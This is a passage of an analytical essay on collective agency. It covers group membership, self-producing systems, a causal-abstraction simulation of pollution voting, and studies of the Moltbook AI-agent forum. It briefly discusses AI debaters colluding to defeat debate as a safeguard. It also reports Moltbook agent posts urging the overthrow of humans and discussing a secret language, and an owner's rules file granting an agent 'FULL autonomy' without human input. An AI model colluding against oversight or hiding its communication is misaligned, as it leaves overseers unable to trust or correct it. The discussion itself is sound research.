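Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, objects that Ritchie requires too much of organised groups, including that their members choose to belong and share intentions. Enslaved workers on a plantation had roles in a structure but did not choose to belong to it, and people in a company often work at odds with one another. Epstein doubts that any single account covers all social groups, and recommends working out the conditions for each kind separately. This seems right for the bicycle company, whose board,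 workforce and shareholders are separate groups with different ways of joining. Cara could lose her job as head of design and still be a director. But Epstein's approach requires investigators to say which kind of group they mean, and "the company" can refer to several.

Margaret Gilbert bases membership on *joint commitment*. In *Walking Together* (1990), she describes two people who have agreed to go for a walk. If one strides ahead without a word, the other has a right to complain, and neither can call off the walk alone. The directors have probably made a joint commitment to the company's aims. An employee who comes in only for the wages may not have done so, and an agency packer may know nothing about those aims. The software supplier has a contract with the company, but it commits the supplier to providing software, not to the company's aim of selling bicycles.

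The remaining rule counts whoever *contributes to the group's decisions* as a member. On its own this is far too broad, because customers and the weather both affect the company's decisions. Strohmaier (2019), in *Group Membership and Parthood*, offers a narrower version in which a member is an agent that is part of the group and that someone has designated to contribute to the group's functioning.

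Each restriction solves a particular problem. A person's hand is part of a reading group because it is part of someone who belongs to the group, and it may even help by holding the door open, but it is not a member because it is not an agent. For the same reason, stones would not be members of a social group even if Congress appointed them to the US Supreme Court. The designation requirement is needed for groups that contain other groups. If a national congress admits only local union branches, the haberdashers in those branches do not become members of the congress. Similarly, the company's subsidiary could be a member of the company without the subsidiary's mechanics being members.

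Someone has designated the invoice model to contribute, so by Strohmaier's rule its membership depends on whether it is an agent. To find out, an investigator would have to draw a boundary around the model and test it, which raises the boundary problem on a smaller scale. But Strohmaier also allows a group to have parts that are not members. Someone who wants to know when the company will pay its bills can therefore count the model as a part and leave its membership undecided.

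| Candidate | Authorisation | Role in a structure | Joint commitment | Contribution to decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | In | In | In | In |
| Employees | In, if acting in the company's name is enough | In | Only those committed to its aims | In, though many affect few decisions |
| Shareholders | In, because they appoint the directors | In, if owning shares is a role | Mostly out | In when they vote |
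| Agency staff | Mostly out | In, unless the role requires an employment contract | Mostly out | Barely in |
| Software supplier | Out | Out | Out | In, if it chooses the model's settings |
| Subsidiary | Out, if it acts only in its own name | In, if the structure covers the whole business | In, if it has joined in the company's aims | In, if the board relies on its advice |
| Invoice model | In, if acting in the company's name is enough | In, if software can fill a role | Probably out | In, but a member only if it is an agent |

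The four rules agree only about the directors. They disagree about both the supplier and the model, which between them delayed the payments.

### An agent that draws its own boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues hoped to avoid such lists by requiring an agent to define its own boundary. The idea goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called it *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually makes the parts it needs to keep running, including its border. The standard example is a cell, whose membrane keeps chemicals close enough together to react and rebuild the membrane. Varela later described a more general property, *autonomy*, which requires processes that sustain one another in the same circular way but need not be chemical.

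*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) argues that some groups and some combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents without the whole being alive. When a person works closely with a computer program, each step depends on the one before, whether the person or the program carried it out. The person supplies the motive and sets the system's limits, but they share the work, so Tomczyk counts the pair as one agent. Groups qualify because their members use language to create norms that then govern the members. Tomczyk uses the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue, which has a power over the people in it that none of them has individually.

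The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a group does not make its members the way a cell makes its own parts. People can also leave a group or belong to several at once, so it is hard to define a group's boundary by its members. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to avoid these problems by holding that a social system consists of communications rather than people, since communications do produce further communications. Mingers replies that Luhmann never properly explains how communications arise from the people who make them. Tomczyk accepts that the problems of self-production and boundaries remain unsolved, but still thinks certain groups are agents.

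The bicycle company fits part of the test well. Sales pay the wages, the wages keep the staff at work, the staff make bicycles, and the bicycles bring in sales. If one of these activities stopped for long, the rest would stop too. The company also renews its workforce by hiring and dismissing people, and it could continue after replacing every founder. Mingers is right that the company did not produce these people, but it did make them employees. Luhmann's version fits hiring well, since an advertisement leads to an application, an interview and an offer, and the person who accepts may write the next advertisement.

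However, the circle of activities includes far too much. Customers' purchases pay for making the bicycles and depend on someone making them, so they belong to the circle as much as the packers' work does. The software supplier's work belongs too, because the company's fees pay for updates that the company needs to keep its payments running. Customers can't be excluded on the grounds that they would live well without the company, because most of its employees would too.

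The boundary is narrower if the group includes only those the company has the power to hire and dismiss. The company can dismiss an employee, send an agency packer home or switch off the invoice model, but it cannot appoint its customers. Its directors are harder to place because the shareholders appoint them, so the company controls its own membership only if the shareholders are part of it. Yet investors can typically sell their shares without anyone else's approval, as Open Casebook notes, so the company does not choose its shareholders, and outsiders decide at least part of who belongs to it.

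### An AI network with owners

Suppose a firm owns a network of forty AI agents that translate documents. When one agent crashes, the others share out its work. The owners choose the models, pay for the servers and start new instances when the network needs them. If they stopped paying, the network would soon shut down, and nothing in it could find another source of money.

Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, deny that designed systems of this kind are agents in the strict sense. People outside such a system decide what belongs to it and what counts as success, and its existence does not depend directly on what it does. The same is true of each program in it, so neither the system nor its programs are real agents. They do not rule out that a designed system could qualify, but nobody had built one when they wrote.

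Stapleton and Froese's best example of a collective agent is an ant colony. It produces its own workers, recognises them by chemical markers and posts guards at the entrance. Its food supply and temperature depend on what the ants do, and the ants adjust their behaviour to keep both within safe limits. A flock of birds is a weaker example. Simulated birds will flock if they avoid collisions, match their neighbours' speed and direction, and stay near the centre. If they stop following these rules there is no flock, so the flock cannot adapt in order to survive. Stapleton and Froese treat collective agency as a matter of degree, and think that institutions which outlast their members may qualify. They are glad that societies are not full organisms, because becoming more like one would take away much of people's personal liberty.

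Including the owners would make the translation network better at maintaining itself, just as the person makes Tomczyk's human-machine pair an agent. But that agent would be the owners and their equipment, not a collective of AI agents. A network that earned its own income, rented servers and replaced its own failed instances would be much more like the bicycle company.

Maintaining oneself is a demanding test, though, and perhaps the wrong one for finding goals. A patient on a ventilator depends on other people to stay alive, but still wants things and tries to get them. The forty agents also keep producing translations when one of them crashes, even if someone else pays for their electricity. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* treats the source of a system's actions as a separate problem from the source of its boundary. A system could start its own actions even if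 someone else had set its boundary.

Self-production does not remove the observer's choice of boundary either. In Barandiaran and colleagues' example, a kitten is not acting when its mother moves it closer for warmth. Tomczyk reports a reply by the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins that if an observer treats the family as one system, the movement starts inside it. Tomczyk accepts this and concludes that observers can pick out autonomous systems in various ways, some of them overlapping. This conclusion is sensible, but it gives up much of the appeal of self-drawn boundaries. An investigator can still check whether a system maintains itself, but only after someone has proposed what the system includes.

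### When the edge is vague

Even a good rule may leave some cases undecided. Suppose five agency packers have accepted permanent jobs at the bicycle company but have not yet signed their contracts. Each could reasonably count as staff or not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of staff, all about equally plausible. If the staff make up a group agent, there might seem to be 32 agents, one for each set.

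The philosopher Peter Unger raised this difficulty for ordinary objects in *The Problem of the Many* (1980). A cloud thins out gradually at its edge, so many slightly different sets of droplets could equally well be the cloud. If they all qualify, there are many clouds where we thought there was one, and if none does, there are no clouds.

David Lewis offers two replies in *Many, but Almost One* (1993). The first is that the candidates overlap so much that people rightly count them as one, much as they ignore a missing crumb when they count loaves. The second is that nobody has decided exactly which candidate the word "cloud" refers to, but a statement is true if it would be true whichever candidate we chose. "There is one company" is then true, because every choice gives exactly one company. "The company has 60 staff" is neither true nor false if some choices give 60 and others 63.

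A further reply is available for groups, because a group is not the same thing as the set of its members. Strohmaier describes a reading group and a chess club with exactly the same members. They are still two groups, because only the reading group may book rooms in the department. If two groups can share one set of people, there is no reason to expect a new group for every set. The bicycle company has one board, one bank account and one name on its contracts, whichever packers we include, and a court that fined it £10,000 would expect to collect that amount only once.

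This reply works because none of the five packers affects what the company decides. It also works for many AI systems. If twenty instances are starting up or shutting down, more than a million different sets of instances could count as the system, but all of those sets may be doing the same work in the same way.

It fails when a doubtful member has a deciding vote. Suppose the company's records give two different dates for the end of Asha's term as a director, and one is the day before the board voted on the Leeds shop. If she was still a director, both conditions passed by two votes to one and the company decided to open the shop. If she was not, Ben and Cara tied one to one on each condition, so neither passed and the company decided nothing.

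## Five countries and a thousand voters: agents inside agents

The bicycle company's view about the Leeds shop came from three directors and a rule for combining their votes. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, simulated a much larger vote, in which a thousand citizens decide how much their five countries pollute. They count a group of decision-makers as one agent when a simpler model that replaces the group with a single decision-maker correctly predicts what the group will do, including after someone changes the group's circumstances.

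### Replacing many decision-makers with one

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. An intervention overrides one of those rules. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) uses two identical rows of dominoes to show why interventions matter. The same event starts both rows toppling, so each fall in one row predicts the next fall in both. But if someone holds up a domino in the first row, the second row keeps falling.

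Jørgensen and colleagues also let the rules respond to one another. A driver's rule might be to take the motorway. If roadworks slow the motorway and her rule changes to taking the coast road, she is responding rationally to the goal of a short journey. In their terms, a decision belongs to an agent if its rule always responds rationally to some utility function. To exclude empty goals that fit any behaviour, they also require the agency to be non-trivial, meaning the rule must change between at least two sets of circumstances.

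Causal abstraction connects a detailed model with a simpler one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses three kinds of simplification: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable, as when "cold" covers every temperature below 15 degrees. To check the simpler model, a researcher intervenes in the detailed model and translates the outcome into the simpler model's terms, then translates the intervention itself and applies it to the simpler model. The simpler model is valid if the two results match for every intervention that has a translation.

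### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues said that one can describe an actor-critic program as a single agent, but they did not show why. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a program that makes a single decision. The actor chooses between two actions, and the critic gives each action a score. Neither aims to get more reward, since the actor's aim is a high score, whatever reward it leads to, and the critic's is to match its scores to the rewards, however low those are.

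Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with a probability of 0.2, and action 1 leads there with a probability of 0.7. Otherwise the program ends up in state 0. State 1 pays a reward with a probability of 0.9, and state 0 with a probability of 0.1. The most accurate scores are

action 0: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

action 1: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted only reward would make the same choices, and the proof shows this holds for all values of the probabilities.

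The simpler, one-agent model has no critic, so nothing in it corresponds to an intervention on the critic. If a hacker reversed the critic's scores, the actor would choose the worse action, and the model would not predict this. It is also unclear what the one agent consists of. In the formal construction, its choice corresponds to the actor's choice alone. The proof shows that the program behaves as a reward-maximiser, but not whether the critic is part of that agent or a tool it relies on, as Otto's notebook is on the embedded view.

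Two agents with the same goal can fail the test that the actor and critic pass. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose by switching alone, so the one-agent model rules out an outcome that can happen. The pair passes if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt to it. Whether two agents count as one agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

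### The vote on pollution

Each simulated citizen has the utility function

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The first term is the benefit of activities that pollute, the second makes each extra unit less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from the world's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The intervention lowers each citizen's a by a different amount, as a tax or a campaign might.

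In the detailed model, all thousand citizens respond to one another until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. The simpler model has just five decision-makers. Each country has a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, with its own numbers A, B and D, and its best level of pollution is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

To estimate D/B, which measures how strongly a country reacts to the world total, Jørgensen and colleagues changed only the preferences of citizens in the other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to estimate each country's A/B from changes in citizens' preferences, and tested the result on 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay at its level before any intervention.

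| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Country model compared with baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are averages over the test interventions, added up across the five countries. For scale, if every citizen's a, b and d were in the middle of the range used, the five countries would produce about 8.3 units of pollution in total under VCG.

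Under VCG, citizens report their utility functions and the country adopts the level that gives them the highest total utility. Payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The sum of functions of this form has the same form, so the country behaves exactly like an agent whose A is the sum of its citizens' a's, and likewise for B and D. The error of 0.062 arises only because the network learned the translation imperfectly.

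Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote, so it has the preferences of its middle voter. The model fits well, but it keeps each country's reaction to the world total fixed. An intervention can make someone else the middle voter, and that person may react differently. This probably explains some of the extra error.

Under the third rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and that citizen's preferences decide. In the largest country, which has 412 citizens, the level a citizen would want if the world's pollution did no harm can range from about 5.5 to 19, depending on their a and b. The intervention changes a by at most 0.1, so it matters much less than which citizen is drawn. This is why even the baseline has a large error. The country model did even worse, although Jørgensen and colleagues gave it the average citizen's reaction to the world total to help it. It may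 have learned patterns from the draws in its training data that did not recur.

This failure is weak evidence that the countries have no goals. Once the lottery is over, each country has a single decision-maker whose utility function has exactly the right form. A model that included who won would describe all five countries perfectly. But a random-dictator country has no goal that stays the same from one draw to the next.

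### Who supplies the groups

Before any of these calculations, someone must decide which parts of the detailed model correspond to which parts of the simpler one. Jørgensen and colleagues call this the variable alignment. It must match each variable in the simpler model to at least one in the detailed model, without using any detailed variable twice. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) likewise treats every such analysis as relative to an alignment. The definition does not require a researcher to group voters by country.

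A researcher could instead group them by birthday, so that each of the five groups has members in every country and no group sets any country's pollution. The researcher could still pair the first group with the first country's pollution, the second with the second country's, and so on. Surprisingly, the error could stay just as low. The network takes all thousand citizens' preferences as inputs, whichever group they belong to, and it can give each group any value of A/B. Whatever the true levels of pollution are, setting

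A/B = 2(q + (D/B)·Q)

makes the simpler model reproduce them exactly. A low error therefore shows that someone can predict pollution from the citizens' preferences, but not that the countries are the right units, or even that they pursue anything. The random dictator fails because it is the only one of the three rules whose results the preferences do not determine. The better evidence that a VCG country is an agent comes from adding up its citizens' utility functions.

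Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have run into the same difficulty. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They even found perfect matches for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues set only one general limit on how interventions translate, which is that they must follow the alignment, and think any further limits should depend on the case.

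One sensible limit for the voters would be that a group's preferences may depend only on its own members. VCG countries would pass, because their A, B and D are sums over their own citizens. The birthday groups would fail, because the researcher paired the first country's pollution with people born in January, yet that pollution would drop if the country taxed its residents born in June.

Another safeguard would be to test the model on a new kind of change. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in circumstances we haven't observed. Without retraining the network, a researcher could force one country's pollution to zero in the simulation and see whether the other four react as the model predicts.

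The researcher could also pair each birthday group with its members' votes, which it does control. But a single decision-maker acting for people in five countries would vote for less pollution everywhere, because pollution in one country harms members in the other four. The real voters consider only themselves, so the one-agent model gets their votes wrong. The researcher could make the model fit by saying that the group's goal is for each member to vote selfishly, but this goal only lists the members' own goals. With suitable limits, then, the method can reject a bad boundary, but a person or a search like those for patterns in cellular automata must still propose one.

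### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that rules out agency at the higher level. It assumes that the simpler model is valid and that every change to its rules corresponds to some change in the detailed model. It then has two conditions:

- The components that make up the group's decision follow fixed rules, which stay the same however the rules governing everything else change.
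- The translation keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends.

If both conditions hold, the group is not a non-trivial agent, because a non-trivial agent's rule must differ between at least two sets of circumstances. Each set of circumstances in the simpler model corresponds to an intervention in the detailed model. The components' rules are the same under all of these interventions, so the same information leads to the same actions. The translation loses none of that information, so the group's rule is also the same in all circumstances.

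The condition about information matters because leaving something out can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a clerk approves every green form and rejects every red one, but a model of his behaviour records only that a form arrived. If another office starts sending mostly red forms, the clerk will approve fewer, and under this model he will seem to have changed his policy. A model that includes the colour shows that he is still following the same rule.

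One proposed use for such results is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to expose flaws in each other's arguments. Debate stops being a safeguard if the debaters collude, so a proof that they do not form a collective agent would be reassuring. But a language model with frozen weights always assigns the same probabilities to its possible replies when given the same text. If the researcher's model includes all the text that the debaters read, the debaters follow fixed rules and the proposition applies to them, even though they could still use that text to coordinate. A useful guarantee would have to cover the training that produced the debaters, much as Kenton and colleagues included the thermostat's designers.

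### Agents at several levels

The umbrella shop and the chain that owned it could both pass a test for goals, but that didn't settle whether they were two agents or one. In the VCG simulation, the citizens respond rationally in the detailed model, as do the countries in the simpler one, and the two descriptions are compatible.

Adding an alliance above the countries shows how the levels can come into conflict. Take two identical countries, each with the utility function 12q − q² − ½Q². If each maximises its own utility, both choose 3 units of pollution and get a utility of 9. An alliance that maximised their total utility would have both choose 2, giving each 12. But if one country sticks to 2, the other does best by polluting 3⅓, for a utility of 14⅔.

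If the alliance's officials control the power stations and hold both countries to 2, the alliance is pursuing its goal, but the countries can no longer pursue theirs. If the alliance instead imposes a fine worth 3 units of utility on any country that breaks the agreement, cheating brings at most 11⅔, so each country chooses 2 for its own reasons, and the alliance and both countries are all agents. Whether there can be agents at both levels therefore depends on how the higher-level agent achieves its goal.

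In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks good mathematics for agents that contain other agents, such as companies made up of departments and bodies made up of cells. A cell regulates its own protein production while the animal it belongs to looks for food, and treating both as agents is useful. He wants a theory that describes agents at every level as the same kind of object and can represent conflicts between levels, including cases where the larger agent gains agency at the expense of its parts.

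The voting simulation does part of this, since countries and citizens have utility functions of the same form. It leaves out another of Kulveit's requirements, that an agent at one level can have goals about another level. A company may want its employees to be more loyal, but the simulated countries have goals only about pollution, not about what their citizens want.

A reader of Kulveit's post sketched a model in which two players act as agents but the pair they form does not. Each player chooses heads, tails or a coin flip, and has a good reason to flip if she thinks the other would otherwise anticipate her choice. Someone who controlled both players would have no opponent to outwit, and two flips would only give a random mix of the four possible outcomes. No goal makes that mix strictly better than the best of the four, so the pair does not act as an agent when both players flip.

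### Bans on minds within minds

Some philosophers and scientists do insist on one privileged level, but they are writing about consciousness. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam stipulated that no organism that can feel pain is made up of parts that can each feel pain separately. He wanted to avoid the conclusion that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single being. Schwitzgebel (2014) points out in *If materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious* that Putnam gave no other argument for the rule.

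Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, has a more detailed rule. The theory scores a system by how far its causal powers go beyond those of its separate parts. Many overlapping systems can have a positive score, but under the theory's exclusion postulate only the highest-scoring one is conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) first finds the set of units with the highest score, then the next, and so on. *System Integrated Information* (2022) adds that if two overlapping systems tie for the highest score, neither counts.

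*Consciousness* (2014) gives two reasons for the postulate. First, a person has a single experience at a time, with no second experience alongside it that contains slightly more or less. Second, if a mechanism belonged to two overlapping conscious systems, we would count the difference it makes more than once.

Schwitzgebel argues that such bans are poorly motivated. Materialists hold that consciousness depends on how matter is organised. He imagines visitors from another planet who look like mammoths and talk like people, but whose heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. He thinks a materialist should accept that these visitors are conscious, and that it is then hard to deny consciousness to the United States, whose people also exchange information and act together. A ban on nesting would block this conclusion, but it has strange results. An election that is large and complicated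 enough could integrate more information than any voter's brain, and by Tononi's rule all the voters would then lose consciousness. A single postal ballot might cause the change, and no voter would behave any differently.

Even if one of these bans is right about consciousness, the reasons for it do not carry over well to goals. People may feel sure that they have only one stream of experience, but they have no similar certainty that only one thing at a time can be trying to limit pollution. Whether a system is goal-directed depends on what it does when circumstances change, and a citizen and a country can both meet that standard.

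An exclusion rule for goals would also give odd results. *Only what exists can cause* places the highest-scoring system somewhere inside the brain, which excludes the body as a whole. If goals worked the same way, Inga would not have the goal of reaching the museum on 53rd Street, because only part of her brain could have it. The paper still accepts that organisms, groups and societies are probably good units for scientific study, because they are more cohesive than most alternatives, and an investigator looking for goals needs only a good unit to study.

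The philosopher François Kammerer proposes a milder ban in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*. He argues, roughly, that a whole is not conscious if it seems so only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about it. The visitors would still be conscious, because their insects know nothing of the creature they make up. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies by imagining a man who processes video for a conscious group. One day the man keeps working only because he thinks the group needs him. By Kammerer's rule, the group might then stop seeing what his cameras show, even though its behaviour has not changed.

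This rule, if applied to goals, would exclude some of the clearest cases, such as the bicycle company, which pursues its aims largely because its directors and staff think about what it needs. An ant colony would qualify more easily, since the ants presumably don't think about the colony.

### Counting causes and blame

The worry about double counting does apply to goals. Suppose voters respond to a campaign by choosing a lower pollution level, and their country's pollution falls by 40 tonnes. Both the voters and the country caused the fall. An auditor who credited each with 40 tonnes and added the two would report a cut of 80 tonnes.

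The auditor can name both the thousand citizens and the five countries, and can add up the contributions of either group, but it is a mistake to add one total to the other. Schwitzgebel notes that if a lower-level cause always left nothing for the larger thing to do, baseballs would never break windows, because only their particles would. The Daily Ant's *philosophy phriday anty nesting and anty combination* (2019) similarly observes that a coffee mug is also trillions of atoms, and that the two descriptions do not compete.

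Either level may give the better explanation. As Schwitzgebel says, an army may have landed at a particular place because it offered the clearest route to the capital, and an account of every soldier's motives would be far more complicated. But someone designing a tax on individuals needs to know how the citizens will react.

Compensation can be counted twice, much like tonnes of pollution. If a country owes £10 million for breaking a treaty, a court that took the full amount from its treasury and again from its citizens would be charging twice for the same harm. Blame is harder to divide. A minister may be at fault for hiding the figures and the government for failing to check them, and blaming one does not reduce the fault of the other. Whether a whole people can be to blame is disputed. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives as its main example the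 debate over the German people's responsibility for atrocities in the Second World War.

Naming only one level can also assign too little responsibility. Under median voting in a large country, a different vote from almost any one citizen would have made little or no difference to the result. If the country is not an agent that can answer for its choice, nobody seems to be responsible for the pollution. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), which is about a group of AI agents, warns that people look for an identifiable leader to blame after a group has acted, and that the most visible one may not be the chief source of what the group did. In a median-voting country, that search would lead to the voter who happened to be in the middle, though that person cast only one vote, like everyone else.

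## Moltbook: AI accounts and the people who run them

The voting simulation started from a list of a thousand citizens. No such list exists for Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with the help of his own agent. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he wanted something like Reddit where only agents could post directly. Within days, accounts on the forum had announced a religion called Crustafarianism, urged the overthrow of humans and discussed a secret language. Some observers took the posts as signs that AI agents were forming purposes of their own.

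Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that people install on their own computers and that can reach their files and messaging apps. The owner describes the agent's personality and interests in a file called SOUL.md, and a timer called the *heartbeat* wakes the agent at intervals to work through a list of tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent joining Moltbook adds a task to this list, which is to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. The agent then reads the feed, may comment or post, and stops until its next visit. Visits were originally at least four hours apart, but on 5 February Moltbook changed the interval to 30 minutes.

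Suppose an owner writes in SOUL.md that her agent is a crab prophet who must win converts, then goes on holiday for a week while the agent preaches every four hours. An observer who counts only the agent will see an AI system spreading a religion, but one who also counts the owner will see a person using a machine to spread a joke.

### How many actors there are

The number of actors on Moltbook depends on which source's counts one uses. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports what the security firm found when it got into the forum's unprotected database on 31 January. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked up every account that had posted by 2 February. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed the forum until October.

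| Counted as one actor | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A registered account | About 1.5 million at the end of January | Wiz |
| A human owner in the database | About 17,000 at the end of January | Wiz |
| An account that had posted | 20,894 by 2 February | Luo and colleagues |
| An X account linked to an agent | 106,916 by 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| An account that had posted or commented | 184,909 by 6 October | De Marzo and colleagues |
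| The whole forum | 1 | Not applicable |

Wiz divided the number of accounts by the number of owners, got an average of 88 accounts per person, and concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But one person may have registered most of the accounts. Wiz's Gal Nagli said he had directed his own agent to register a million (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* gives an earlier figure of 500,000. If the total of 1.5 million includes a million of his, everyone else had about 29 accounts each, and very few of those accounts had posted anything.

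Zerhoudi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their data, 99.99 per cent of the X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent, so they concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. That conclusion is too strong, because one person can open several X accounts, and 71 per cent of these accounts had a default picture and no biography.

The number of AI agents is uncertain too. Wiz found that a person could post as an "agent" by sending Moltbook a simple web request, and that the forum could not check whether an AI had written the post.

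### Telling owners from agents by the clock

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from independent AI behaviour by looking at when accounts posted. The data covered the forum's first 14 days and included 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts. Li reasoned that an agent posting on its heartbeat should leave similar gaps between posts, whereas a person might prompt it at any moment. The measure of irregularity was

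coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give a coefficient of variation of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and 29.9 per cent were unclear. The autonomous group was about 1,510 accounts, fewer than 3 per cent of all the accounts in the data.

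The crab prophet would score low and count as autonomous, although its owner had told it what to preach. Regular timing is good evidence that nobody is prompting an agent hour by hour, but it does not rule out influence from the owner's instructions. An owner can even instruct an agent to act independently. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a rules file that grants a Moltbook agent "FULL autonomy" and orders it not to wait for human input.

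A high score is not conclusive either. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may post off schedule because another user mentioned it, its software retried a failed request, or its owner's laptop had been shut. It may also wake on time and decide not to post. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts that were still active in March and found that 99 had irregular timing. The busiest had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so it was plainly automated. Unlike Li, the researchers included comments, but their result still shows that an automated account can be highly irregular.

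Events during the fortnight could also have made regular accounts look irregular. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, and Li describes removing only gaps shorter than a second. An account that posted exactly every four hours all fortnight, except for one 48-hour gap, would score 1.1 and count as human-influenced. The new heartbeat interval has a similar effect. An account that posted every four hours for five days and then every half-hour for five days would score 1.2, even if no person ever intervened. Accounts that joined after both events would avoid these problems, so it is hard to say how many accounts Li misclassified.

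Li also checked whether irregular accounts showed other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language or an owner whose X account looked disposable. Neither the content nor the ownership signals were significantly associated with timing, with a strength of association of 0.04 for both on a scale from 0 to 1. Li concludes that the three signals capture different kinds of human influence, which is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements to go out on the heartbeat. But we would expect the same result if timing did not measure human influence at all. Li acknowledges that support for the method therefore comes mainly from the shutdown.

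### What the shutdown measured

A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the forum returned, every agent's login had expired, and a person had to set up each new one. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9 per cent overall and treats the difference as confirmation that irregular accounts are the human-influenced ones. The 36.9 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the 54.8 per cent reported elsewhere in the paper.

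However, owners who were watching their agents closely would naturally log in first. The result is therefore evidence about which owners were paying attention, and an attentive owner may still let the agent write everything. Li also reports that regular accounts were unusually common in the days after the restart, at 47.9 per cent, and explains that they didn't need a human to reconnect them. That contradicts the explanation for the first six hours, which assumes that every account did.

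The dates of the outage are also unclear. Li says it lasted from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, nearly 68 hours. But Li also counts 101 comments from four busy accounts on 2 February, so the forum may have restarted a day earlier, after 44 hours. In that case, the "first six hours" in the analysis began a day late. Li completed the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

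### Where the famous posts came from

Li searched for the first appearance of six themes that had attracted attention, and compared how common each was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account to post it | Fall in its share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
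| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li attributed a theme to people if the first account to post it had irregular timing or if the theme's share more than halved. The second criterion is weak. Agents often wrote about "my human", and Li traced this to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that they share something they had helped their human with. But this theme declined more steeply than three of the four that Li attributed to people. Themes may have declined because the novelty wore off, or because different accounts came back after the restart. Li's conclusion that people were behind the theme of hostility to humans rests entirely on such a decline.

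Li searched for the origins of trends using keywords, including "existence" for consciousness and "humans are" for hostility, so the earliest match may have had little to do with the later trend. Li also suggests that the first consciousness post was too sophisticated for an AI to have written unaided, but language models easily write fluent posts about neuroscience.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, gives a simpler explanation in Huamani's report. Models have learned from Reddit posts and from science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something that resembles both. If he is right, thousands of agents could write about overthrowing humanity even if their owners didn't ask for it and the agents shared no aim.

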